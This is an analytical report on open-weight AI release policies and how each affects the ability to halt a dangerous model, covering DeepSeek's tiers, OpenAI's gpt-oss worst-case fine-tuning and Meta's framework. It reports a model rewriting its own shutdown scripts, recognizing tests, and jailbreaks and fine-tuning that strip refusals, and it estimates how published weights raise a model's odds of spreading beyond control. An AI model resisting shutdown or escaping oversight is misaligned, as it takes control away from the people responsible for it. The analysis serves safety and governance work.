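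The assessment also covered only hacking, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models. AISI planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, when the results could no longer affect the decision to publish. A delay meant to keep a halt possible would have to give evaluators full access to the model and enough time to test it before release.

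While the weights were still private, Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that he expected their publication to undercut most AI policy ideas, which rely on control over a few companies, but also to bring a boom in entrepreneurship. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

### What xAI and Meta did with their older models

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5. The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025) quotes Musk calling it "our best model last year" and promising to open Grok 3 in about six months, which meant around the end of February 2026. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, presents the release as part of the competition with Chinese developers of open models.

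In May 2026, after the February date had passed, Epoch AI's *Grok 3* page still listed the weights as closed, although xAI already had a successor in its Grok 4 series. The delay did not make a halt harder, since xAI kept control of Grok 3 for longer. But a developer can miss a voluntary deadline for any reason, and outsiders cannot tell from the missed date whether it found a danger or changed its business plans.

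Meta built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models, then started the closed Muse series in April 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said at the time that the series would also include open models (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model on 5 August, according to LLM Reference, a catalog of AI models. Five days later, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model for laptops that it had trained to imitate its larger closed one. It also promised to release Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, as an open model (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that this would happen in the next few weeks.

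If Meta had kept to that timing, it might have released its best model's weights before it had a better model. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta instead released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and would not say whether it would open that model's weights. On 12 October, Meta released the stronger Muse Wonder, also closed. Three days later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights it had promised. The announcement gives no version number, but the file name of its promotional image refers to Muse Spark 1.2. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) reports that Meta acknowledged the open model is weaker than Muse Wonder.

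Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This describes a habit of releasing models once they are superseded, with no minimum wait or minimum gap in ability.

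| Model | First announced or offered | Promise | Weights published | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 14 February 2019 | Review after six months | 5 November 2019 | 264 days |
| Grok 2.5 | 2024 | – | August 2025 | At least 7 months |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | About February 2026 | Still closed in May 2026 | More than 14 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | By 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
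| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | "Next few weeks" from 10 August | 15 October 2026 | 71 days |

Only Moonshot kept to a promised date, and its wait was the shortest. Meta's wait was supposed to last a few weeks but lasted more than nine. Both 2026 waits were still shorter than the 90 days that Google allowed for replacing SHA-1.

Whether a model has been superseded is also a poor measure of how far behind it is. Muse Spark 1.3 arrived 28 days after version 1.2, so a rule requiring only a successor would have let Meta publish version 1.2 at that point. METR estimates that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in the 71 days that Meta actually waited, and by about 1.07 in Kimi K3's 11 days. Meta has published no performance data for Muse Wonder, according to Kitson, so outsiders cannot measure the gap between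 Meta's best closed model and its best open one.

Published models of this kind can now also run on smaller machines. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. An authority trying to halt it could not rely on finding the copies in data centers.

### What happens to the dates when someone calls a halt

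A calendar delay keeps running during a halt unless the rule pauses it. For example, a company might have a rule that it publishes each model's weights six months after launch. It launches models on 1 January, 1 March and 1 May. On 15 May it finds that the May model can evade its monitoring, and shuts the model down. The rule still requires the company to publish the January model's weights on 1 July, the March model's on 1 September and the halted May model's on 1 November.

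A company that voluntarily promised to publish a model could break that promise, as xAI did with Grok 3. It would have less freedom to do so if a contract or law required publication. The company also might not hold the only copies. Seven outside platforms offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta published it, so at least some of them had probably received the files in advance. A halt during the final days of a wait would have to cover those partners too.

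A stop clause would deal with this by suspending publication as soon as someone with the authority to call a halt did so. The suspension would have to cover every waiting model that might share the dangerous ability, since the March model in the example may have a weaker form of the ability the company found in May. It would also have to last until evaluators had cleared each model, because a suspension that expired after a fixed period would only replace one automatic release date with another.

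Under a successor rule, unlike a fixed delay, a halt can prevent the event that triggers publication. If the company stops building new models, nothing supersedes the May model, and its weights stay private without any special clause. The March model is less protected because its successor already exists, so the rule permits publication even though the company has shut that successor down. A careful rule would count only successors that are still in service. The company would probably want this anyway, since the March model is once again its best product.

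The freeze also depends on what the halt covers. If the company shuts down the May model but continues training, it may launch a repaired version in July. The May model then counts as superseded, so the successor rule allows the company to publish the model it halted. Only a stop clause, or a halt that also covers training, prevents this.

*Thoughts on open source AI* is mainly about misuse, and it assumes that the best closed model behaves well and can help catch attacks made with weaker open ones. A commenter on the post points out that the closed model's developer might halt it because of doubts about its alignment while open models kept improving. Defenders would then lose the lead that had made the older models seem safe to publish, so halting the best model is also a reason to reconsider the release dates of weaker ones.

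## Releasing only models that trail the best available

Under a relative threshold, whether a developer may publish a model's weights depends on how the model compares with its rivals. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that publishes the weights of its main models, has the most detailed rule of this kind. It posted a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website on 3 December 2026.

DeepSeek says in the summary that it will keep publishing weights and wants to manage the risks without losing the benefits. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists the benefits DeepSeek has in mind: research and business move faster, outsiders can inspect how a model behaves, users can keep their data on their own machines, and society depends less on any single point of failure. The last benefit is also why open models are hard to halt.

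### How DeepSeek assesses a model

DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service and as downloads. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model that DeepSeek has cleared for its own servers does not automatically qualify for release as a download.

DeepSeek tests each model in four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It defines loss of control as a state in which humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). The definition covers self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Most developers' policies base their triggers on misuse, so DeepSeek is unusual in making the ability to shut a model down part of a release decision. But this criterion concerns whether people can stop a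 particular model, and a government could still be unable to stop every copy of a model that obeys its operators.

In each domain, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. To illustrate the difference between ability and tendency, 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, contrasts a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to with one that does so readily.

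Safeguards can differ greatly between hosted and downloaded models, because server-side filters don't apply to downloaded copies. DeepSeek therefore repeats the tests in all four domains with those filters off for every model it plans to publish.

The testers then estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and state how uncertain they are and why. They also record the release's marginal contribution, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models, and its cumulative contribution, which is presumably the combined risk of this and other releases.

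### The three tiers

DeepSeek assigns a model to a tier by comparing it with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading models that companies offer only through a controlled interface. It compares them separately in each domain rather than by overall ranking, so a model that is average overall could still be in the top tier for biology.

| Tier | Position in the domain | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
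|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety assessment, including the unguarded test |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, below the leading closed models | Also a red-line analysis, stricter safeguards, consideration of a staged release and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Also a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek must record internally |

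A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek will not accept. DeepSeek takes its red-line categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing. L2 and L3 combine a relative threshold with something like a capability ceiling, because the comparison with rivals determines when DeepSeek has to check whether a model is close to a red line.

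Outsiders will struggle to verify that check. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. It does promise a model card with each release that lists the domains it tested, summarizes the results and gives its reasons for publishing.

At L2, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that still work after release. Safety training and careful filtering of the training data partly qualify because their effects are in the weights, although a downloader can undo some of them. Server filters do not qualify. DeepSeek also relies on license terms that cover the harms in its four domains, but these bind only people who are willing to obey them or whom a court can reach.

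DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. The company keeps its testers separate from the teams that manage releases, which protects the test results from pressure to launch. But the committee includes people whose job is to build and sell the models, and nobody outside the company has a veto. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce their own safety promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

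Of the L2 conditions, staged release could do the most to keep an emergency halt possible, because a model could run on monitored servers for months before anyone can download it. But DeepSeek only has to consider staged release, and the committee could reject it or choose a wait as short as Kimi K3's 11 days.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not release the model as it stands. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists its options, which include suspending the release, substituting another version of the model and removing the dangerous abilities. DeepSeek has to take any of these steps before publication. After publication, it will monitor public reports and research about the model and accept complaints.

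### What the tiers guarantee

If the tests measure the right things, publishing an L1 model makes no new capability available for download and so closes no haltable window. But a domain score can hide a single new ability, as GLM-5.3's hacking score hid its skill at building exploits. A slightly weaker model may also be much smaller. If it runs on a laptop while the strongest open model needs a rack of processors, publishing it lets many more machines run nearly the same capabilities.

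An L2 release raises the open frontier and can bring it almost to the level of the best closed model. DeepSeek's rule sets no minimum gap, in ability or in time, between the released model and the best closed one.

Suppose evaluators score hacking ability in points. The best open model has 50 points and the best closed model has 60, and the best closed score rises steadily by 10 points every three months. DeepSeek always builds a model that scores two points below the best closed model, and publishes it after it passes the L2 checks.

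| Month | Best open model before release | Best closed model | DeepSeek's model | Tier | Best open model after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 58 | L2 | 58 |
| 3 | 58 | 70 | 68 | L2 | 68 |
| 6 | 68 | 80 | 78 | L2 | 78 |
| 9 | 78 | 90 | 88 | L2 | 88 |

At the start, open models trailed the closed frontier by 10 points, or three months. After each release they trail by two points, or about 18 days. A government that needed a month to identify a capability and order a halt would have had enough time before DeepSeek's first release, but not after it.

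The table also shows how the permitted level of danger rises. In month 0, a model with 60 points would be L3, and DeepSeek would have to keep its weights private unless it found a safety margin. In month 3, the same model, unchanged, would be L2 because the closed frontier has risen to 70. Once DeepSeek has published its 68-point model, the 60-point one is L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval.

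The red lines are supposed to stop this climb. If DeepSeek's red line for hacking were at 75 points, its red-line analysis should block the 78-point model in month 6. But if another developer without red lines publishes a 79-point model first, DeepSeek's model trails the strongest open model. That makes it L1, and only L2 and L3 require a red-line analysis. The red line is therefore guaranteed to apply only until another developer publishes a model above it.

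L3 does not keep weights private in every case either. If DeepSeek built a model stronger than any closed one and found a wide enough safety margin, it could publish the weights. The public would then first get the new capability as a download, and a halt would have been possible only while the model was still inside DeepSeek, when perhaps nobody else knew about it.

DeepSeek compares its models with ones that people can download or use through an interface, which implies that it leaves out other companies' unreleased models. This makes the rule stricter, since a model reaches L3 as soon as it matches what rivals offer, even if they have something stronger internally. The drawback is that what DeepSeek may publish then depends partly on when rivals launch their models. If one of them launches a much stronger model, a DeepSeek model that was L3 the day before may become L2 without any new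 evidence about its safety. DeepSeek might also cause this change by launching a stronger hosted model itself, if its own models count among the references. The relative threshold would then work much like a successor rule.

### The rule applied to DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813, its flagship open model, on 13 August 2026, 16 weeks before it announced the tiers. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which came out on 25 November, 104 days after the release. The two organizations agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

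Concordia AI compared V4 Pro 0813 with its April predecessor, with the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, and found the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open and the best closed models in each area. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work. Its ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods was limited.

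If the tiers depend on capability, these results suggest that V4 Pro 0813 would be L1 in every domain. This is an inference, not DeepSeek's classification. It fits CAISI's estimate that the April version trailed the frontier by about eight months. But Concordia AI chose its own comparison models, whereas DeepSeek would have compared the model with the strongest ones available when it was deciding whether to publish.

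It is also unclear whether DeepSeek compares models by capability or by risk. Yicai Global describes an L1 model as less capable than the strongest open model, while 程 describes it as less risky. The two readings could put V4 Pro 0813 in different tiers. Concordia AI found that it was less capable of covert manipulation than its predecessor, because its attempts were easier to spot. It had also become more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but was still clearly worse at this than the other models tested. The model would be L1 for manipulation if judged by capability, but might be L2 or higher if judged by risk, if that included its willingness to persuade people on harmful topics.

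The same problem arises with loss of control. In the most striking result, V4 Pro 0813 rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down. It did this in 40% of the relevant cases when tested without guardrails and in 12% with them. A shutdown script is a short program that stops the model's run, and an agent with access to the computer's files may be able to edit it.

A cloud company that runs a published model can end the job or cut the power using controls the model can't reach. But someone who runs it as an agent on a home computer, with permission to change any file, may be relying on a script like the ones in the test to stop it, without the guardrails that prevented 70% of the rewrites.

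Concordia AI advised care in interpreting these percentages because the model often showed signs of recognizing that it was in a test, particularly on benchmarks of shutdown resistance. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, which would make the true rate higher, or it might treat the scenario as a puzzle and do things it would not do in ordinary work. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that the behavior appeared in scripted tests and not in live use. However, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), published the month before, offers some support. It reports that a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

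The risk from some downloaders may be greater than the tests without guardrails indicate. When Concordia AI attacked the model with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training), the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points. Concordia AI tested the model only through an interface, so it did not measure what people could get from the model by altering its weights.

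At L1, DeepSeek would not have needed a red-line analysis or the committee's approval before publishing V4 Pro 0813. It could still have judged the shutdown results unacceptable and held the model back, as it could in any tier, but L1 would not have triggered a closer look at those results. A rule that sorts models by capability tends to miss a weak model that resists shutdown.

### Inkling and the case for marginal risk

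Thinking Machines Lab made a similar comparison for Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open models that it does not consider the most capable at the frontier. It mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond what existing open models already pose. It called a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio as well as text, its ease of customization or its greater accessibility might make an existing harmful ability easier to use.

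The company tested whether the models had dangerous knowledge and could use it, whether they would help with harmful requests, and how they responded to harmful images and audio. Both performed in line with other open models. Outside groups also tested them: FAR.AI for weapons and hacking, Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Another study fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous they could become. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

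This test is broader than DeepSeek's L1, because it could cover a weak model that is unusually cheap or convenient. It is looser in another respect, because a model that performs in line with other open models may match the strongest of them in some domain, and DeepSeek would treat that model as L2.

The argument for judging releases by their marginal risk is that people can substitute one model for another. If a criminal can already download GLM-5.3, keeping a weaker model private will not prevent a crime, but it will deprive researchers, companies and defenders of something useful. The argument also applies to emergency halts. If one published model has already closed the haltable window for a capability, a second model with the same capability cannot close it again. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk, because evaluators can run the same tests on two models without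 predicting how much harm either will do.

The substitution argument is much weaker for loss of control. A criminal picks the model that works best for the crime, so releasing a weaker one adds little risk. But a model whose own behavior is dangerous can cause harm even if nobody chose it for a harmful purpose. Suppose that the strongest open model rewrites its shutdown script in 5% of cases and a new, weaker one does so in 40%. Many people will use the new model because it is cheaper or faster, including some who would otherwise have used the stronger one, which they could stop more reliably. The release therefore adds risk without advancing any dangerous capability. To measure that risk, a developer would have to compare the models' behavior as well as their capabilities, and estimate how many people will switch.

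### How small steps accumulate

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, which every release can raise. Suppose developers agree that an increase of less than three points in hacking ability is immaterial, and they publish eight models in a year, each two points better than the best open model before it. All eight pass the test, but by the end of the year open models have gained 16 points, an increase that would have failed if it had come in a single release.

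Developers could prevent this by measuring every release against the best open model as of a fixed date. The first release, two points above that baseline, would pass, but the second, four points above it, would fail. The second developer could reasonably object that the first model is already public, so withholding the second would keep only two more points of ability from the public. Because each developer controls only its own small step, each can be right that its release makes little difference, even though the releases together make a large one.

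DeepSeek evidently recognizes the problem, since it requires testers to record cumulative as well as marginal contributions. But its tiers still depend on a comparison with the models available at the time. A developer worried about accumulation could set a limit on the cumulative figure and treat any model that exceeded it as L3.

Thinking Machines Lab instead proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage and letting each release inform the next. It argues that a series of small steps is safer than one large step because defenders can learn from each, but that the stages have to move quickly or what defenders learn will be out of date. This is a good argument about hacking, where defenders can repair software between releases. The approach does less to keep a halt possible, because if the eighth release turned out to be dangerous, a government could not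 withdraw the first seven, even if nobody had reported any harm from them.

### What the rule does when the frontier stops

A halt could leave the best closed models in service but stop companies from training stronger ones. In the numerical example, the closed frontier would stay at 60 points. DeepSeek could still publish its 58-point model as L2, but its 68-point model would be L3 in month 3 and stay L3 until the halt ended. The relative threshold would become fixed at the level where the closed companies stopped, but open models could catch up completely to that level.

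Less drastic pauses have a similar but smaller effect. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to have more time to improve its safeguards. If the model also launches two months late, any DeepSeek model that can't be classified as L2 until the closed frontier moves past it will get that classification up to two months later.

The outcome is less certain if a government orders a company to withdraw a model already in service. Suppose the withdrawn model scored 60 points and the next-best closed model scores 55. If DeepSeek counts only models that people can still use, its own 58-point model becomes L3, and the halt has made the rule stricter. If DeepSeek still counts the withdrawn model, the 58-point model remains L2, and the committee could approve publishing a model almost as capable as the one the government had just judged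 too dangerous to run. A rule meant to protect the halt would drop the withdrawn model from the references and suspend L2 releases in that domain until evaluators knew what had made the model dangerous.

Developers of open models might also ignore the halt. If one of them published a 68-point model while the closed frontier was still at 60, a 65-point DeepSeek model would be below the strongest open model but above the leading closed ones, so it would meet the definitions of both L1 and L3. Under L3, it would stay private unless DeepSeek found a safety margin, but under L1, DeepSeek could follow its rival past the point where the closed companies had stopped, because the capability was already public.

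## Fixed capability ceilings and the tests behind them

A fixed capability ceiling does not depend on what rivals release, whereas under a relative threshold such as DeepSeek's, a rival's release can immediately make a model publishable. To set and apply a fixed ceiling, the developer picks a harm to prevent, specifies the ability a model would need to enable it, tests for that ability, and keeps the weights private if the model has it.

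OpenAI's biology threshold addresses the risk of a biological attack by someone without expert training. The company rates a model's capability as High if the model could give a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. Nobody can safely test that directly, so OpenAI uses stand-ins, such as whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. A low score suggests that the model lacks a skill an attacker would need. If the score is high, OpenAI still has to judge how much the skill would help.

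OpenAI can sell access to a model with a High rating. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and offered it with safeguards running on OpenAI's own servers. People who download a model's weights don't get those safeguards, so the same threshold works as a ceiling for open-weight releases.

### The gpt-oss release

On 31 March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would publish an open-weight reasoning model within the year. He delayed the launch in June, citing an unexpected technical breakthrough that needed more time, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. In July, a week before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests. Once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. His colleague Aidan Clark gave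 the same reason, saying "This one can't be deprecated," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

OpenAI published two models on 5 August, less than four weeks later. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-center processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, needs 16 gigabytes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tested the larger model against its Preparedness Framework, a policy that covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. The version OpenAI planned to publish was below the framework's High level in all three areas.

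That result is weak evidence of what a downloader could turn the model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore simulated a capable attacker. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch. They first fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing dangerous requests, which cut refusals to near zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

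One biology test asked detailed questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version of the model meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. A developer that measured only refusals would have concluded that the model was harmless.

The fine-tuned model did worse on practical laboratory problems. OpenAI asked models to find the errors in 108 published procedures, and all of them scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. They also fell short of the strong experts on a new test that used 52 procedures nobody could look up online. OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already placed below High, and gpt-oss trailed o3 on almost every biology test. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss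 one point ahead of o3, but the model card puts o3 ahead. The two documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, so a gap that small means little.

Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed three points below o3's. On five simulated networks, no model completed any scenario without help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as running out of time, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach. Later models overcame many such weaknesses without anyone training them specifically to attack. Within a year, the open model Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack.

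OpenAI tested self-improvement only on the ordinary gpt-oss model and did not make a worst-case version. The tests covered repairing software, reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own engineers and replicating research papers, and the model showed no advance over OpenAI's existing models. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss was far from the High threshold and that a little more training was unlikely to get it there.

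OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking. The company also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web access. OpenAI added two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, when they came out during the assessment. On most tests, at least one other open model then scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. They had fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably overstated the difference.

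The decision therefore rested on both a fixed ceiling and a relative comparison. If a developer requires a model to pass both, the comparison can only make the rule stricter, because a model above the ceiling stays private even when its rivals are just as dangerous. But the comparison became easier to pass during the assessment, and delaying release long enough could make it easier for any model to pass.

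Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured its model against a shifting standard, under its own framework and without outside oversight. The objection about a shifting standard is fair for the comparison with other open models, but less so for the High threshold, which did not change. OpenAI did get outside advice from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, who reviewed the fine-tuning method but could not block the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

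In October 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of the two gpt-oss models trained to sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI's closed models have since moved much closer to the framework's upper limits, and in August 2026 the company was worried about a hacking category above High. If OpenAI built another general-purpose open model with its current methods, that model could fail a test that gpt-oss passed, even with the threshold unchanged.

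### Meta's thresholds

Meta's current policy is the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, formerly the Frontier AI Framework. It starts from catastrophic outcomes in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control. For each outcome, Meta describes scenarios that could lead to it and tests how much a model would contribute.

| Level | When a model reaches it | What Meta requires |
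|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | No specific safeguards against these outcomes before deployment |
| High | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a scenario | Tighter protection of the weights, and safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate before deployment |
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of deployment | The same condition for deployment, stricter control of the weights, and further development only if the risk is acceptable |

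These levels apply to both hosted and downloadable models, but the same level can lead to different decisions for each. Suppose a model rated High is safe enough only if filters on Meta's servers block certain requests. Meta could offer it as a service but not publish its weights.

Meta's baseline is mostly fixed. An outcome counts only if people could not bring it about using existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so a rival's new model does not disqualify it. The Critical level is an exception because it requires a model to "uniquely" enable a scenario. A model can lose its Critical rating when another model enables the same scenario, but it could still be rated High, which would require safeguards.

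The current version also responds to an earlier complaint. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticized Meta for publishing the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own framework, although the framework did not commit Meta to disclosing one. Meta now promises a preparedness report for each frontier release, open or closed, and an update when a closed model becomes open, as Muse Spark 1.2 did in October 2026. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers all three areas for the first model in that series. Meta may redact these reports and makes each deployment decision internally, with approval from its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk.

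### The tiers in *Beyond the Binary*

Özcan and colleagues propose matching a model's openness to the evidence that releasing it is safe. They do not number their tiers or set the thresholds between them. They want government AI safety institutes to develop those thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

Most models would stay open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded the safety thresholds but offered a clear scientific benefit, the developer could let verified researchers download it, much as medical databases give approved scientists access to patient data. A more restrictive option would be a sandbox, where researchers could work with the model but never receive the weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer would not release the model.

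For an emergency halt, the line between verified downloads and a sandbox matters most. A model in a sandbox is as easy to stop as any closed model. With verified downloads, an authority would know whom to contact, but it would depend on every holder obeying and on nobody having leaked a copy. Suppose 200 laboratories hold the weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

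1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

These figures are invented, and in practice the risks would not be independent, but a single leak is enough to make a restricted download public.

### Which abilities could defeat a halt

Any dangerous ability can be a reason to call a halt, but some abilities could also make a model harder to halt. A model that can copy itself, obtain computing power or hide from its operators could keep running on machines whose owners want to obey a halt order or don't know they are hosting it. Biological knowledge doesn't make a model harder to switch off. A ceiling on it still preserves the developer's ability to stop a model that starts helping people make pathogens, because models above the ceiling stay closed.

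Publication makes some of these abilities more dangerous than they were in the closed model. To spread by itself, a closed model has to steal its own weights, find machines to run on, install itself and avoid detection. Suppose its chances of managing these steps are 10%, 50%, 80% and 50%, each given success at the step before:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2%

Once the weights are public, the model can simply download them, so the first step is almost certain to succeed:

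1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20%

The model is ten times as likely to spread as before, even though it is no more capable. A developer that tests only whether a model can escape from its servers would miss this increase. To set a ceiling for open weights, the developer has to assume that the model already has a copy of itself and test whether it can complete the remaining steps needed to spread.

Self-improvement affects a halt differently. If a published model can do much of an AI researcher's work, people outside the halted companies can use it to build a stronger model that the halt would not cover. They would still need computing power to train it, so controls on large clusters could slow them down.

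Whether a model resists shutdown depends partly on its inclinations, which are a poor basis for a ceiling because further training can change them. OpenAI's researchers, acting as attackers, removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals this way, and a downloader could presumably train a compliant model to resist shutdown too. The developer therefore needs to know how well the model could resist if someone trained it to. The model's behavior as published still matters, because most downloaders will never retrain it.

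The two companies' tests cover these abilities unevenly.

| Ability | OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss | Meta's current framework |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself to other machines | None listed | Outside the two loss-of-control outcomes it measures |
| Obtaining computing power | None listed | Outside those outcomes |
| Doing AI research | Tested, but without worst-case fine-tuning | Measured, as a threat to the company's ability to keep up with safety testing |
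| Recognizing tests or evading monitors | None listed | Measured |
| Resisting shutdown | None listed | Meta promises to test and report on this, but has no separate threshold for it |

Meta defines loss of control as a situation where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with significant real-world effects, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. It measures two outcomes, losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in use. It sets aside other routes to loss of control until researchers can describe and test them more rigorously. DeepSeek's broader definition includes self-replication.

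Meta also considers loss of control about as likely with internal use as with open release. That may be right, but it doesn't account for how much harder it is to stop a model once its weights are published.

Worst-case fine-tuning would suit these abilities well. Testers could train a model to spread through a sealed network and measure how far it got. But the test itself would be dangerous because it would create the kind of model that a halt is supposed to stop. OpenAI kept the weights of its fine-tuned gpt-oss models private, but a model trained to escape would need much stronger containment.

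### Abilities that emerge after release

A ceiling can fail if someone later gets more capability out of the weights than the testers did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and fairly simple software around the model. They also estimated that gpt-oss could solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. OpenAI reported scores for 12 attempts. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make hundreds of attempts, but that many on a live network would probably attract attention. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford the extra attempts, and the same weights become more useful to them.

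In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. This substantially increased the models' dangerous abilities in biochemistry and hacking, and the increase was greater in larger models. A developer that runs its worst-case test on a small version of a model could therefore underestimate how dangerous the large version is.

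OpenAI answers that an outsider would struggle to do better because it used its own training methods, which it considers the best in the field. Three further techniques for improving the hacking results each added no more than four percentage points. This is good evidence about attackers in August 2025, but weaker evidence about attackers in 2027, who will have the same weights and better methods. A developer can leave a safety margin below the ceiling, but it has to guess how much those methods will improve.

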